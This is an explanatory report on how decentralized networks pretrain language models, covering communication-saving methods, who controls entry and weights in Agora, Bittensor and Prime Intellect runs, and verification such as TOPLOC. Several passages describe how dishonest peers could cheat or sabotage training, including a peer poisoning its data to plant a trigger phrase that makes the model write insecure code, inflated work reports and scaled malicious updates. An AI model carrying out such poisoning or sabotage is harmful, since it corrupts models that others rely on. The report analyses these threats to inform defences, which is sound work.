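# Trust and verification in open networks that pretrain language models

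## How separately owned machines train one language model

Most language models are trained in data centres that a single company owns or rents. A few projects instead train them over the internet, on machines that belong to many different people and firms. Some of these owners are volunteers, and others earn digital tokens for taking part. The owners may not know one another, and the organisation behind the project may not know who they are, so the project needs a way to decide whose contributions to trust. The ways a participant can cheat undetected depend on what the machines send one another, so this section begins with how training works.

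### Pretraining and the size of a gradient

Pretraining is the first stage in making a language model. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage of text. At each step, a computer runs a batch of text through the model and calculates the loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the tokens that came next. It then calculates the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each weight would change the loss. An optimizer, usually AdamW, uses the gradient to adjust all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The computer then repeats the step with the next batch.

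One chip would take far too long to do this, so developers divide each batch among many. Under data parallelism, every machine holds a full copy of the model, computes a gradient on its share of the batch and exchanges it with the others. They all apply the average gradient, so their copies stay identical. A gradient contains one number per weight, so each message is about as large as the model. Data centres can carry that traffic. In *Agora*, a technical report from the company Pluralis Research, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) put the speed of links between chips in one server at hundreds of gigabytes per second, and between servers at tens of gigabytes per second.

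Home connections are thousands of times slower. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (Epoch AI, 2025) considers training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Sending and receiving one 32-bit number per weight would take about eight days. DeepSeek-V3 was trained in roughly 235,000 steps, so with one exchange per step the whole run would take about 5,000 years. Under the same assumptions, an exchange would fit into ten minutes only if the model had about 600 million weights or fewer. Avraham and colleagues estimate that even at a few hundred megabits per second, a model with billions of weights needs tens of minutes per exchange, whereas a data centre finishes an entire step in under a second.

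### One round of local training

The way out is to communicate rarely. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, worked out how to do this for language models at Google DeepMind. They adapted federated averaging, an older technique in which separate devices each train a copy of a model on their own data and then average the results. Later networks have changed the details, but a round still goes like this, with *R* standing for the number of peers (the participants that contribute computation):

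1. Every peer starts round *t* from the same shared weights, θ⁽ᵗ⁾.
2. Each peer *r* trains alone on its own portion of the text for *H* steps and arrives at its own weights, θᵣ⁽ᵗ'ᴴ⁾.
3. It subtracts where it ended from where it began. The difference, Δᵣ⁽ᵗ⁾ = θ⁽ᵗ⁾ − θᵣ⁽ᵗ'ᴴ⁾, is its pseudo-gradient: it does the job of a gradient but sums up *H* steps of training.
4. The peer compresses the pseudo-gradient and sends it out.
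5. Everyone averages the same set of compressed pseudo-gradients, Δ̂ᵣ⁽ᵗ⁾, and updates the shared model:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \alpha \, \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \hat{\Delta}_r^{(t)}$$

Here α is the outer learning rate, which sets how far the shared model moves. If a weight starts at 1.00 and three peers' local training brings it to 0.94, 0.90 and 0.92, their pseudo-gradients are 0.06, 0.10 and 0.08, which average 0.08. If α is 1 and compression loses nothing, the new shared weight is 0.92, the average of the peers' three weights. A smaller α would move the shared weight only part of the way to that average.

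DiLoCo adds to this equation by passing the average through a second optimizer with momentum, so each update keeps some of the direction of earlier ones. In the main experiment, eight workers trained a model of 150 million weights with *H* set to 500, communicating 500 times less often than usual. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better), against 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of computation and data. Increasing the number of local steps from 50 to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

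Later comparisons have been less favorable. When peers train separately, their copies of the model diverge, and averaging those copies improves the model less than the same amount of synchronized training would. Drawing on follow-up experiments with DiLoCo, Epoch AI estimates that moving from one node to eight is equivalent to a 1.5-fold loss of training compute, and extrapolates to a sixfold loss at 10,000 nodes. The 10,000-node figure is far beyond any tested scale, but there is little doubt that the loss grows as nodes are added.

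### Making the message smaller

When machines exchange updates less often, each message is still as large as the model. *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) reduces the size of each message instead. Each machine keeps a running total of its recent gradients, re-expresses small blocks of that total as a mixture of waves (much as JPEG does with a picture), and sends only the strongest few components. The rest stays in the total and can be sent later. For a model of about 300 million weights, this cut traffic per step by a factor of 85, from 637 to 7.5 megabytes, with no loss of accuracy on three standard benchmarks. The machines still had to exchange data at every step.

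SparseLoCo, which Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) present in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, makes exchanges between peers both infrequent and small. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method's largest use so far, a run that produced a model of 72 billion weights. In that run, each peer cuts its pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers and keeps only the 64 largest in each block, regardless of sign, a step called top-k selection. The peer then applies 2-bit quantization, which rounds each remaining number to one of four levels so that two bits are enough to record it. Error feedback makes up for much of the lost information. The peer stores everything that selection and rounding left out, shrinks it by 5%, and adds it to the next round's pseudo-gradient, so a small change that keeps recurring eventually grows large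 enough to send. An uncompressed block at 32 bits per number takes 131,072 bits. The compressed block takes 896 bits, about 146 times fewer, because each of its 64 values needs 2 bits for its level and 12 for its position.

Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods on a model of 512 million weights, with eight workers and 10 billion tokens of text. The fourth column is the product of the second and third.

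| Method | Size of one message | Exchanges | Size × exchanges | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | about 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, *H* = 15 | 512 MB | 163 | about 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 10 MB | 2,445 | about 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, *H* = 15 | 17 MB | 163 | about 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

Sarfi works at Covenant AI, which trains with SparseLoCo, and DeMo's poor result conflicts with what its designers, Peng and colleagues, found. They trained on ten times as much text as Sarfi did, and they took the ordinary optimizer's learning rate from published recommendations because tuning it for the full run would have taken too much compute. The ranking of the compressed methods is therefore less certain than the savings in traffic, which can be calculated directly. SparseLoCo also still does worse as workers are added. With 50 local steps per round, its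 best loss on the same model rose from 2.78 with eight workers to 2.88 with 32, while ordinary training stayed at 2.69.

In Covenant-72B, up to 20 peers trained for 20 minutes at a time (*H* was 30) and then spent about 70 seconds on communication, so their chips were busy for roughly 94% of the run. Lidin and colleagues report link speeds of at most 500 megabits per second down and 110 up, which are hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. At 146-fold compression, each peer's message is about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it at 110 megabits per second would take more than two minutes, and downloading the messages of 19 other peers at 500 would take about ten. The transfer times would be much closer to 70 seconds if the speeds were in megabytes per second, but the peers would then have had connections far faster than an ordinary home or office line.

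### Splitting the model by layers

The methods described so far require each peer to hold the whole model. For Covenant-72B, that meant a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, which few individuals own. Pipeline parallelism lets less powerful machines take part. A language model is a stack of layers, each taking the output of the one below as its input, so a network can split the stack into consecutive stages and give each machine one. Text enters at the first stage. Each stage computes its layers and passes the result, a table of numbers called activations, to the next, and the last stage calculates the loss. Gradients then pass back through the stages in reverse order, and each machine works out the changes to its own layers.

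When a model is split into stages on different machines, data must also pass between the stages. In Pluralis-8B, the run that Avraham and colleagues report, a passage of 4,096 tokens with 5,120 numbers per token produces 671 megabits of data at each boundary between stages. Sending that over a 200-megabit-per-second line takes over three seconds, for one passage and in one direction. Pluralis therefore designed the model so that the information crossing a boundary always fits into about 51 numbers per token, which cuts the transfer time to a few hundredths of a second. Transfers should be less of a problem for larger models, because doubling a model's width doubles the traffic at each boundary but quadruples the computation in each stage, which leaves more time to send data while the machines compute.

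Pluralis-8B used both kinds of parallelism. It had seven stages with many machines in each, and every 20 steps the machines in a stage averaged 5% of their weights in the background. No outside contributor held more than one stage, but Pluralis ran its own machines in all seven and saved the checkpoints (stored copies of the weights), so the company had every part of the model.

The design also affects how easily others can check a peer's work. A peer with a full copy of the model sends a complete proposed update, which anyone else with a copy can test, but a pipeline peer sends intermediate results that are hard to evaluate without the other stages.

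### Peers, validators and operators

Besides peers, which the Bittensor network calls miners, a run has an operator, the organisation that designs, launches and maintains it, and often validators, which check or score the peers' work. In Covenant-72B, each peer uploaded its pseudo-gradient to its own cloud storage, where everyone in the run could read it. A validator fetched and scored the uploads and published a list of the ones to use, and all peers downloaded and applied those pseudo-gradients. The operator, Covenant AI, prepared the training text and set the learning rates, which it changed partway through when progress slowed. In Pluralis-8B, by contrast, the operator's own services screened newcomers and monitored the run.

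The power of a validator shows in a more general form of the update equation, from Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, an account of an earlier and smaller run:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \Delta_k$$

Each of the *K* peers now has its own weight *wₖ* instead of an equal share. If the validator's scores set *wₖ* to zero, peer *k* has no influence on the model that round. If a bad update receives a large *wₖ*, every honest peer applies it.

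Some networks add a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in common so that no single one can secretly alter it. Covenant-72B used Bittensor. The training takes place off the chain. As Bittensor's *The network* explains, the chain records who takes part, combines the scores that validators submit, and pays out its token, TAO, accordingly. It also gives all participants a common clock for deadlines and a public place to post the keys to their storage. The token gives strangers a reason to lend expensive hardware, but also a reason to cheat. Validators must lock up some TAO as stake before they may score anyone. The chain does not examine pseudo-gradients, so it permanently stores any mistaken scores along with the correct ones.

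### Four questions about a stranger

A network that accepts work from strangers has to find out four things about each contribution: who sent it and whether they are really a separate participant, whether they did the work, whether the work helped the model, and whether it hides harm. A small invented example shows why one good test would not settle all four.

Suppose the shared model has a loss of 2.500 on some test text. Peer A trains honestly for 30 steps, and its update lowers the loss to 2.496. Peer B does no training. It copies A's upload and posts it as its own before the deadline. The copy also lowers the loss to 2.496, so B passes a test of whether its update helps. Lidin and colleagues name this kind of copying as a central problem for an open network that rewards peers for lowering the loss. Peer C does train for 30 steps, but it starts from an outdated copy of the weights, so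 its update raises the loss to 2.503 and fails the same test.

Peer D trains on the text it was given but adds a few hundred passages of its own, which teach the model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. The test text never contains that phrase, and D's update lowers the loss to 2.496, just as A's did. A log of D's computation would also show plenty of real training. D's update differs from A's only in its hidden harm, which neither the loss nor the amount of work reveals.

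The remaining problem is establishing who owns each account. B may have stolen A's work, or B may be a second account belonging to A's owner, who then collects two rewards for one piece of work. The two uploads are identical in both cases, so comparing them can't show which happened.

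## What "permissionless" means and who still controls entry

In a permissionless training run, any person or organisation that meets published conditions may contribute without the operator having to approve them. Projects that run this way took the term from blockchains. In a whitelisted run, only participants the operator has approved may contribute.

People often hear more in the word than a rule about entry. A reader may assume that a permissionless run has no one in charge, or that its contributors own the result. Those are separate matters, and at least five arrangements determine how open a run is:

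- who may join, and who can later throw a participant out;
- who judges whether a participant's work is good enough to use;
- who combines the updates into the next version of the model;
- who holds the full weights;
- who can halt the run.

A run can be open in one respect and closed in another. Only whitelisted participants could join INTELLECT-1, but anyone can download its weights, as Lidin and colleagues did to compare them with Covenant-72B. Strangers could join Pluralis-8B, but each of their machines received only one of the model's seven stages.

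### How Agora admits a machine

Avraham and colleagues call the Pluralis-8B run on their Agora system permissionless, but also write that it was "not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". Both statements can be true if "permissionless" refers only to joining the run.

To join, a contributor runs Pluralis's client program, which contacts the Authorizer, a single service that Pluralis operates. Most of the published conditions concern hardware and network speed. A machine needed at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds. Pluralis also accepted only certain graphics cards, nearly all of them consumer or workstation models, because it wanted to show that Agora did not depend on data-centre hardware. That rule would have excluded the eight-B200 servers that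 trained Covenant-72B.

The limit on delay in effect restricts where participants can run their machines. Pluralis Research's guide for newcomers, *Agora Client*, advises renting a machine in North America because the existing peers are there and hosts elsewhere routinely fail the test.

The Authorizer also checks that the client is an unmodified copy of Pluralis's release, that other peers can reach the machine, and that the contributor has an identity the operator can later ban. The identity is an access token from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. According to Pluralis Research's *Contributor Join Flow*, the token is used only to identify the contributor, and all machines using the same token share one score. Anyone with an email address can get a token, so it identifies an account and not necessarily a person.

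None of this requires Pluralis to know the applicant, and Avraham and colleagues write that they do not personally know many of the 176 operators who contributed. But Pluralis can change the hardware requirements, the joining rate and the capacity limit during a run, so the published conditions are only its most recent settings.

Capacity kept out far more applicants than the checks did. Pluralis admitted at most 60 outside machines at a time, and the run filled up within two days. During the run, the Authorizer received 3.3 million requests to join and refused 99.98% of them. The run being full accounted for 89% of the refusals. The refusal rate overstates how hard it was to get in, because a full run had no waiting list and clients could only ask again, some of them thousands of times. Of the 612 internet addresses that sent requests, 208 got in at least once, after a median wait of 5.8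 hours. These figures exclude people who read the requirements and never applied.

Agora has a queue, but it only spaces out arrivals when there is still room. Each time a machine joins, the peers have to reorganise the shared directory they use to find one another, and too many arrivals at once could destabilise the run. While it waits, a new machine downloads the weights of the stage the Authorizer assigned it. These weights are out of date by the time the download finishes, so the machine spends 400 steps receiving averaged weights and another 100 processing text before its own weights count in the average. These 500 steps take roughly seven hours, at about 50 seconds per step.

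The Authorizer also issues each admitted machine a credential, which other peers can check without contacting Pluralis:

1. The Authorizer records the machine's identity, its public key and an expiry time, and signs the record with its own private key. Every peer has the matching public key and can confirm the signature.
2. When two machines connect, each presents its credential and checks the signature on the one it receives.
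3. Each machine then signs the opening messages of the connection with its own private key. Someone who had merely copied another machine's credential could not do this.

Peers can therefore turn away an intruder by themselves, and training never has to wait for a central server. But the credentials are short-lived, and only the Authorizer can renew them. To expel a machine, Pluralis declines its next renewal, and honest peers reject the machine once its credential expires.

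### What a check on the client can prove

Pluralis checks the client to keep out altered code that might corrupt the model. Such checks usually compare a fingerprint of the program, a short number that changes if any file changes, with the fingerprint of the official release. But the contributor owns the machine that computes the fingerprint, so they could alter the code and still report the official fingerprint.

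Suppose a contributor keeps two copies of the client and alters one so that it sends noise instead of trained weights. The contributor runs the check on the unaltered copy, receives a valid credential and uses it with the altered one. Every later signature check succeeds, because the signature proves only that the Authorizer admitted the holder of the key, not which program is now using it. Stronger evidence would have to come from a chip that the contributor cannot tamper with and that records and signs a list of the software the machine has loaded. Pluralis's hardware requirements do not include such a chip.

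Avraham and colleagues acknowledge much of this when they discuss monitoring. They write that once a machine has joined, Pluralis has no privileged way to inspect it or confirm that it is doing its work, and sees only what the machines report and what they publish to one another. Pluralis Research's *Overview* of Agora lists defence against peers who deliberately disrupt training as future work, "not yet implemented". The check probably does catch outdated versions and careless tampering. Some of the refused clients had been modified, but a count of refusals cannot include modified clients that passed.

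An altered client could do real damage because Agora relies on clients to report their work accurately. In the published algorithm, each machine counts the passages it has processed, and that count determines how much its weights influence the average. The middle stages had about 16 machines each. If all of them did equal work, each would have about 6% of the influence. A machine that claimed ten times its true count would have 10 shares out of 25, or 40%, unless another safeguard caught it.

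The client also contains the rule that makes a failing machine shut itself down, and a contributor could remove that rule. Pluralis trained a model of about a billion weights to test what happens when machines that keep failing stay in the run. Training slowed markedly while fewer than about 85% of the expected machines completed each round of averaging, and recovered after the faulty machines left.

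### What stayed in Pluralis's hands

Contributors could join only the five middle stages. Pluralis ran the first stage on eight machines of its own and the last on 16. It also kept four machines in each middle stage. Contributors sent their weights to these machines, which did all the averaging and sent back the corrections. Avraham and colleagues give a practical reason for this: if a machine disconnected while averaging its share of the weights, every copy of the stage would miss that part of the update.

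The contributors depended on Pluralis much more than it depended on them. Pluralis trained the first 5,000 steps without outside machines. When many contributors left at once around step 40,000, the loss recovered within a few thousand steps. But if Pluralis had switched off its first stage, no text could have entered the model, and contributors could not have replaced that stage. Pluralis could have ended the run this way, or continued it alone by not renewing contributors' credentials.

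Avraham and colleagues also write that no single party ever possesses the full weights, which was true of the contributors but not of Pluralis.

Some of these arrangements may be temporary. Avraham and colleagues eventually want to do without central orchestration, and Pluralis has since changed how text moves through the model. In Pluralis-8B, programs called trainers carried each passage from one stage to the next. Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?* describes a September 2026 test run, Pluralis-13B, in which peers passed their results directly to one another.

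### Open registration on Bittensor

Templar-1B, the run that Lidin and colleagues described in 2025, and its much larger successor Covenant-72B had no counterpart to the Authorizer. A participant registered on the Bittensor blockchain, used the blockchain to post the key to a storage account, and began uploading pseudo-gradients. The developers of Templar-1B did not control who registered or what hardware participants used.

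They also let peers change the training script they supplied, hoping that competition for rewards would lead to better methods. Pluralis checks the client program before accepting any work, while validators on Bittensor check the work itself. A dishonest client can therefore do harm on Bittensor only if its uploads pass the validators' checks.

Taking part could still require a lot of hardware even when registration was open. In Templar-1B, one H100, a data-centre chip, could do more than the default amount of work in a round. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues expected each peer to have at least eight of the newer B200s, because every peer had to hold the whole model. At 32 bits each, 72 billion weights take up 288 gigabytes. AdamW also keeps two running averages for every weight, which brings the total to 864 gigabytes, not counting gradients or activations. An Agora contributor held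 about 900 million weights, which need about 11 gigabytes on the same assumptions. So Pluralis had stricter entry rules, but far more people could afford the hardware.

The participation figures support the same conclusion, though the two projects counted differently. Pluralis thanked 176 node operators, and at least 70 registered identities contributed to Covenant-72B. The number of participants behind those identities may be higher, because a registration can pass to a new owner, or lower, because one owner can hold several.

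Rewards in Templar-1B also favoured large contributors. The formula squared the gap between a peer's score and the lowest score, so doubling the gap quadrupled the reward. Lidin and colleagues wanted the owner of ten GPUs to run one strong peer rather than ten weak ones. Someone with a single modest machine could register but might have earned very little.

Registration also didn't guarantee that a peer's updates would go into the model. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round of Covenant-72B, and the validator selected 16.9 of them. Each peer did its own averaging but had little freedom in how to do it. A peer that used a different list of updates would have ended up with different weights from everyone else, and its later updates would have scored badly.

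The choice of the list of peers therefore mattered more than who did the arithmetic. Bittensor has many validators, whose influence depends on stake, but Templar-1B relied on the one with the most stake for both the list of selected peers and the location of the checkpoints from which newcomers started. Lidin and colleagues describe this as a simplification that later versions could decentralise.

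Both runs also depended on commercial cloud storage, which Cloudflare provided for Covenant-72B. With this storage, peers did not have to connect to one another directly, and every upload received a reliable time stamp. But all updates passed through the provider, so an outage there would have stopped the exchange. A peer that lost its storage account could not have contributed, even if the blockchain still listed it.

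In April 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor and blamed the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre'*). Dare accused Steeves of suspending token payments to Covenant AI's subnets, the sections of Bittensor that each run a separate project. Steeves replied that he has no power to suspend them (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*). Dare and Steeves had co-authored the 2025 paper on Templar-1B, so even people who had built the system together disagreed about who controlled it. Stopping payments would not delete a model, but it would leave strangers with little reason to keep lending expensive servers to the run.

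| | Agora (Pluralis-8B) | Templar-1B and Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Anyone who passes Pluralis's checks, up to 60 machines at a time; Pluralis can expel them | Anyone who registers on Bittensor, though Covenant-72B called for eight B200s |
| Who judges the work | Pluralis monitors whether machines respond and keep up; the average counts the amount of work they report | Validators score the uploads and select the best |
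| Who combines the updates | Pluralis's machines | Every peer, using the validator's list |
| Who holds the full weights | Pluralis | Every peer; Covenant AI also published checkpoints of the 72B model |
| Who can halt the run | Pluralis | The operator, the leading validator or the storage provider could interrupt it, but any peer could keep the weights |

### Broad and strict uses of the word

Some people use "permissionless" broadly, for any run with open entry. This use marks a difference, since Pluralis did not choose its contributors one by one, as the operator of a whitelisted run does. If the word required openness on all five counts, neither column of the table would qualify, and we would have no short way to distinguish these runs from INTELLECT-1. Limiting the number of contributors also need not be a form of vetting. Pluralis had a technical reason for its cap, since more copies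 of a stage make averaging slower and more likely to fail.

On the strict view, a run is permissionless only if nobody can refuse, expel or shut out a participant. The argument for this view is that people take the word to mean this, and developers encourage them to. Avraham and colleagues describe models as "collectively owned", and Lidin and colleagues describe participation as "fully democratized". Dare wrote that builders had come to Bittensor on the promise that "no single entity controls it", and called the promise a lie. Contributors who commit hardware believing such claims have reason to feel misled if they learn that one company can end their participation.

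The broad use of "permissionless" does little harm if writers apply it only to entry and describe the other four arrangements separately. Covenant-72B then qualifies, although joining was expensive. Pluralis-8B does too, although Pluralis could change the conditions during the run and expel anyone it had admitted. Covenant-72B's validator could do much the same as expel a peer by leaving it off the list round after round. But everyone in that run could read the uploads, so other participants could score them again and dispute the decision, whereas Pluralis could decline to renew a credential without showing anyone its evidence.

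## Vetted contributors in INTELLECT-1, INTELLECT-2 and Psyche

The simplest protection against dishonest contributors is for the operator to approve each one beforehand and then treat whatever the approved machines send as honest work. The company Prime Intellect ran INTELLECT-1 this way in 2024. It opened part of its next run, INTELLECT-2, to anyone, and had to build checks for that part. Another company, Nous Research, planned to move its Psyche network from a whitelist to open entry.

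### INTELLECT-1: built for crashes

INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion weights, trained on 1 trillion tokens over 42 days (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*). The run started with four nodes, each a server with eight H100 chips, and grew to as many as 14 nodes, or 112 chips, on three continents. Thirty sponsors supplied servers at some point in the run. Some were companies, such as Hugging Face and Arcee AI, while others appear in the acknowledgements only under online handles.

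Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT–1*, invited anyone to contribute, but at first only through the company's own platform. Jaghouar and colleagues give no criteria for accepting a sponsor. Unapproved entry was difficult because all nodes communicated over a virtual private network, which a machine can enter only if the administrator (presumably Prime Intellect) lets it in. The team also added nodes only every few days, pausing the whole run for 30 to 60 minutes each time while the new node copied the weights from another. With so few arrivals, the company could deal with each sponsor individually.

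The software had safeguards against machine failures. Each node sent a heartbeat signal every two seconds, and the system removed any node that sent none for six seconds. If a node failed while the group was averaging pseudo-gradients, the others repeated the averaging without it. These measures handled ordinary departures, but when four of 12 nodes disappeared at once, training suffered and the team restored a saved checkpoint.

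None of this would have stopped a node that sent every heartbeat on time but submitted bad pseudo-gradients. Suppose 13 honest nodes each compute a pseudo-gradient of 0.10 for some weight, and a fourteenth sends −1.30. The sum is zero, so the round's 38 minutes of training contribute nothing to that weight. The attacker could do roughly the same to every weight by training honestly and multiplying its pseudo-gradients by −13 before sending them.

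Compression did not limit how large the values in such a message could be. Each node rounded its numbers to 256 levels, spread over six standard deviations on either side of their mean. Each node calculated this range from its own numbers, so an update 13 times too large would have had a range 13 times as wide.

A node that sent bad data would also have been hard to identify, because INTELLECT-1 used ring all-reduce. In this method, the nodes form a circle, and each adds its numbers to a running total from one neighbour before passing it to the next. Most of what a node receives is therefore a mixture of several nodes' work, unlike the separate uploads in Covenant-72B.

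Prime Intellect could accept these weaknesses partly because the sponsors donated their machines. A contributor who earns nothing for a round gains little by faking the work, so the main dangers were sabotage, faulty hardware and hacked servers. Payment would have given contributors more reason to cheat, and Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1 Release* listed "new economic incentives" among the next steps.

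### INTELLECT-2: outsiders generate, trusted machines train

For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect trained an existing model, QwQ-32B, by reinforcement learning rather than pretraining a new one. The model attempts problems, and a program marks its answers, which are called rollouts. The run used 285,000 problems in mathematics and coding, and each round needed 16 answers to each of 256 problems (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). The training method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem. The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely.

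The work divides naturally into separate jobs, and Prime Intellect opened only one of them:

| Role | Task | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout worker | Generates answers and calculates their rewards | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Validator | Checks the workers' files | Trusted machines only |
| Trainer | Updates the weights | Trusted machines only |
| Relay server | Passes new weights on to the workers | Trusted machines only |
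| Orchestrator | Invites workers, assigns tasks and monitors machines | A central service |

The open job, generating rollouts, was also the largest, taking about 4.5 times as much computation as training. The hardware requirement was four RTX 3090 consumer graphics cards, according to Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT-2*.

Prime Intellect called INTELLECT-2 permissionless, but a worker still had to register, wait for a signed invitation from the orchestrator and keep sending heartbeats. An Agora machine depends on the Authorizer in much the same way. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that the central services were possible single points of failure and required trust that might not suit a more open network. Of the 18 contributors they thank by name or handle, eight also appear among the sponsors of INTELLECT-1, so open entry brought in fewer new people than one might expect.

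### How TOPLOC checks an answer

A rollout worker can save money by running a smaller model than the one it was assigned, or the right model at lower precision. To catch this, INTELLECT-2 used a method developed at Prime Intellect and described in *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). The method relies on the final hidden state, a long list of numbers that the model computes just before it chooses each token. Changing the model or the prompt changes these numbers.

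1. The worker generates an answer one token at a time. Every 32 tokens, it takes the 128 largest numbers in the hidden state and notes their positions.
2. It encodes them as a polynomial, a formula that gives back the right number for each position. This takes 258 bytes, whereas the full hidden states for 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes in the smallest model that Ong and colleagues tested.
3. The worker uploads the answer together with these proofs.
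4. A validator runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model and finds the 128 largest numbers for itself.
5. It looks up their positions in the worker's polynomial and compares the two sets.

The fourth step takes little computing time because the validator already has the whole text. A worker must generate tokens one at a time, and its chips spend most of that time moving weights in and out of memory, while the validator can process all the tokens together in one pass. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reported that, in a later project, the median check used one twenty-fifth of the computing resources needed to generate the answer again.

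INTELLECT-2's validators reduced their work further by checking only a random sample of the submitted files, usually within a minute. Workers could not predict which files would be checked, and a worker whose file was rejected was penalized and expelled. If validators checked one file in ten, for example, a worker who faked every file would have a 12% chance of submitting 20 without being caught.

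The two sets of numbers rarely match exactly, because chips round intermediate results slightly differently. TOPLOC uses the largest numbers because rounding disturbs them least, and it allows some mismatch. Computers store each number as an exponent, which gives its order of magnitude, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. At the 16-bit precision that Ong and colleagues mostly used, a proof fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents agree.

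Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC with different chips and software. Honest work never produced more than 28 mismatched exponents, while adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and substituting another model produced at least 125. TOPLOC therefore accepted all the honest work and rejected all the altered work. However, the team chose the thresholds after analysing much of the same data, so the result shows a wide gap between honest and altered work in the settings they tried, but is weaker evidence about other settings.

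Evidence from live use is harder to interpret. During SYNTHETIC-2, workers generated four million answers and Prime Intellect imposed 37 penalties. It reported a false positive rate of 0.000925%, which is 37 divided by four million and so assumes that every penalised worker was honest. If some were cheating, the real rate was lower. The figure also doesn't measure how much cheating went undetected.

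### What a valid proof leaves open

A TOPLOC proof shows that the right model processed a text, but not that the model wrote it. A worker could have a small model write the answer, then produce the proofs by running the large model over the finished text once, as the validator does to check them. Ong and colleagues say that TOPLOC cannot detect this.

INTELLECT-2 added a separate test for text generated by a smaller model. A large model usually assigns a high probability to the tokens it generates, so validators looked for text with too many tokens that the large model rated very unlikely. They also rejected an answer if the model had assigned a probability of 0.1 or less to ending it there, since workers could save computation by stopping early.

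The second version of TOPLOC addresses the problem more directly. It makes the random part of choosing a token reproducible, according to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025). A model can choose a token by adding random noise to every candidate's score and picking the one with the highest result. If the noise comes from a known seed, a validator can generate the same noise and estimate whether the worker followed the procedure.

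Smaller changes are still hard to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation, and they expect minor prompt edits and light fine-tuning to be harder to detect than the changes they tested.

Workers in INTELLECT-2 could also have misreported rewards, because they calculated the rewards themselves. The only check that Jaghouar and colleagues describe is that the values fell within set bounds. Suppose eight of 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. GRPO then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If the worker swaps the two values, every reward is still within bounds, but training favours the wrong answers. A validator could prevent this by marking the answers again, which is easy in mathematics and somewhat harder for code, because the validator must run it.

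A rollout can do harm even when its answer and reward are correct. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) used rollouts that earned full reward to teach other participants' models unwanted behaviour.

### Why gradients are harder to check

TOPLOC's shortcut does not work for pretraining. A validator repeating 30 steps of local training must do all 30 in order, because each step starts from the weights produced by the last. Training already processes every passage in a single pass, so knowing the result in advance saves no time. Rounding differences also carry over from one step to the next, whereas each rollout starts from weights that the trainers have published.

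Rollouts are also much smaller than pseudo-gradients. An answer of several thousand tokens takes up tens of kilobytes, compared with about 2 gigabytes for one compressed pseudo-gradient in Covenant-72B. A program can mark a single answer right or wrong, whereas a pseudo-gradient has value only through its effect on the model.

INTELLECT-2 avoided these difficulties by computing all gradients on trusted machines. It could do this because someone else had already pretrained the model, and most of the remaining computation went into generating answers. In pretraining, nearly all the computation goes into gradients, so an operator that computed them all itself would leave outsiders almost nothing to do.

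### Prime Intellect after INTELLECT-2

For SYNTHETIC-2, in June 2025, Prime Intellect promised that anyone could join without a waitlist or permission and contribute as much as they liked. In three days 1,253 chips joined. They generated training data but did not train a model. The largest model did not fit on one server, so it was split across groups of machines, with each machine in a group holding one part. Validators checked each group's final output and, if it failed, replayed the proofs stage by stage to find the first faulty machine.

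Prime Intellect presented this data as the basis for another distributed reinforcement learning run, but says it ran both training stages of its next large model, INTELLECT-3, on a single 512-chip cluster over two months. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes further training of an existing model with 106 billion weights on up to 512 H200 chips.

Prime Intellect's list of posts up to June 2026 has no title announcing another run on outsiders' machines, and SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the company as training customers' models on managed cloud clusters. Outsiders can still contribute training tasks through a public website, the Environments Hub.

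Security may partly explain the change. In INTELLECT-2, outsiders' machines ran code that the model had written, and Jaghouar and colleagues warned that more complex coding tasks would need stronger isolation. INTELLECT-3's training included software engineering tasks.

### Psyche: a public record of who took part

Psyche is for pretraining, so it cannot keep gradient computation on trusted machines as INTELLECT-2 did. Its machines exchange heavily compressed updates after every step, using a successor to DeMo called DisTrO. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes a coordinator that runs on the Solana blockchain as a smart contract, a program that the blockchain's computers all run. The coordinator keeps the list of participants, moves the run from one phase to the next and supplies random numbers that decide who trains on which text, but it does no training itself.

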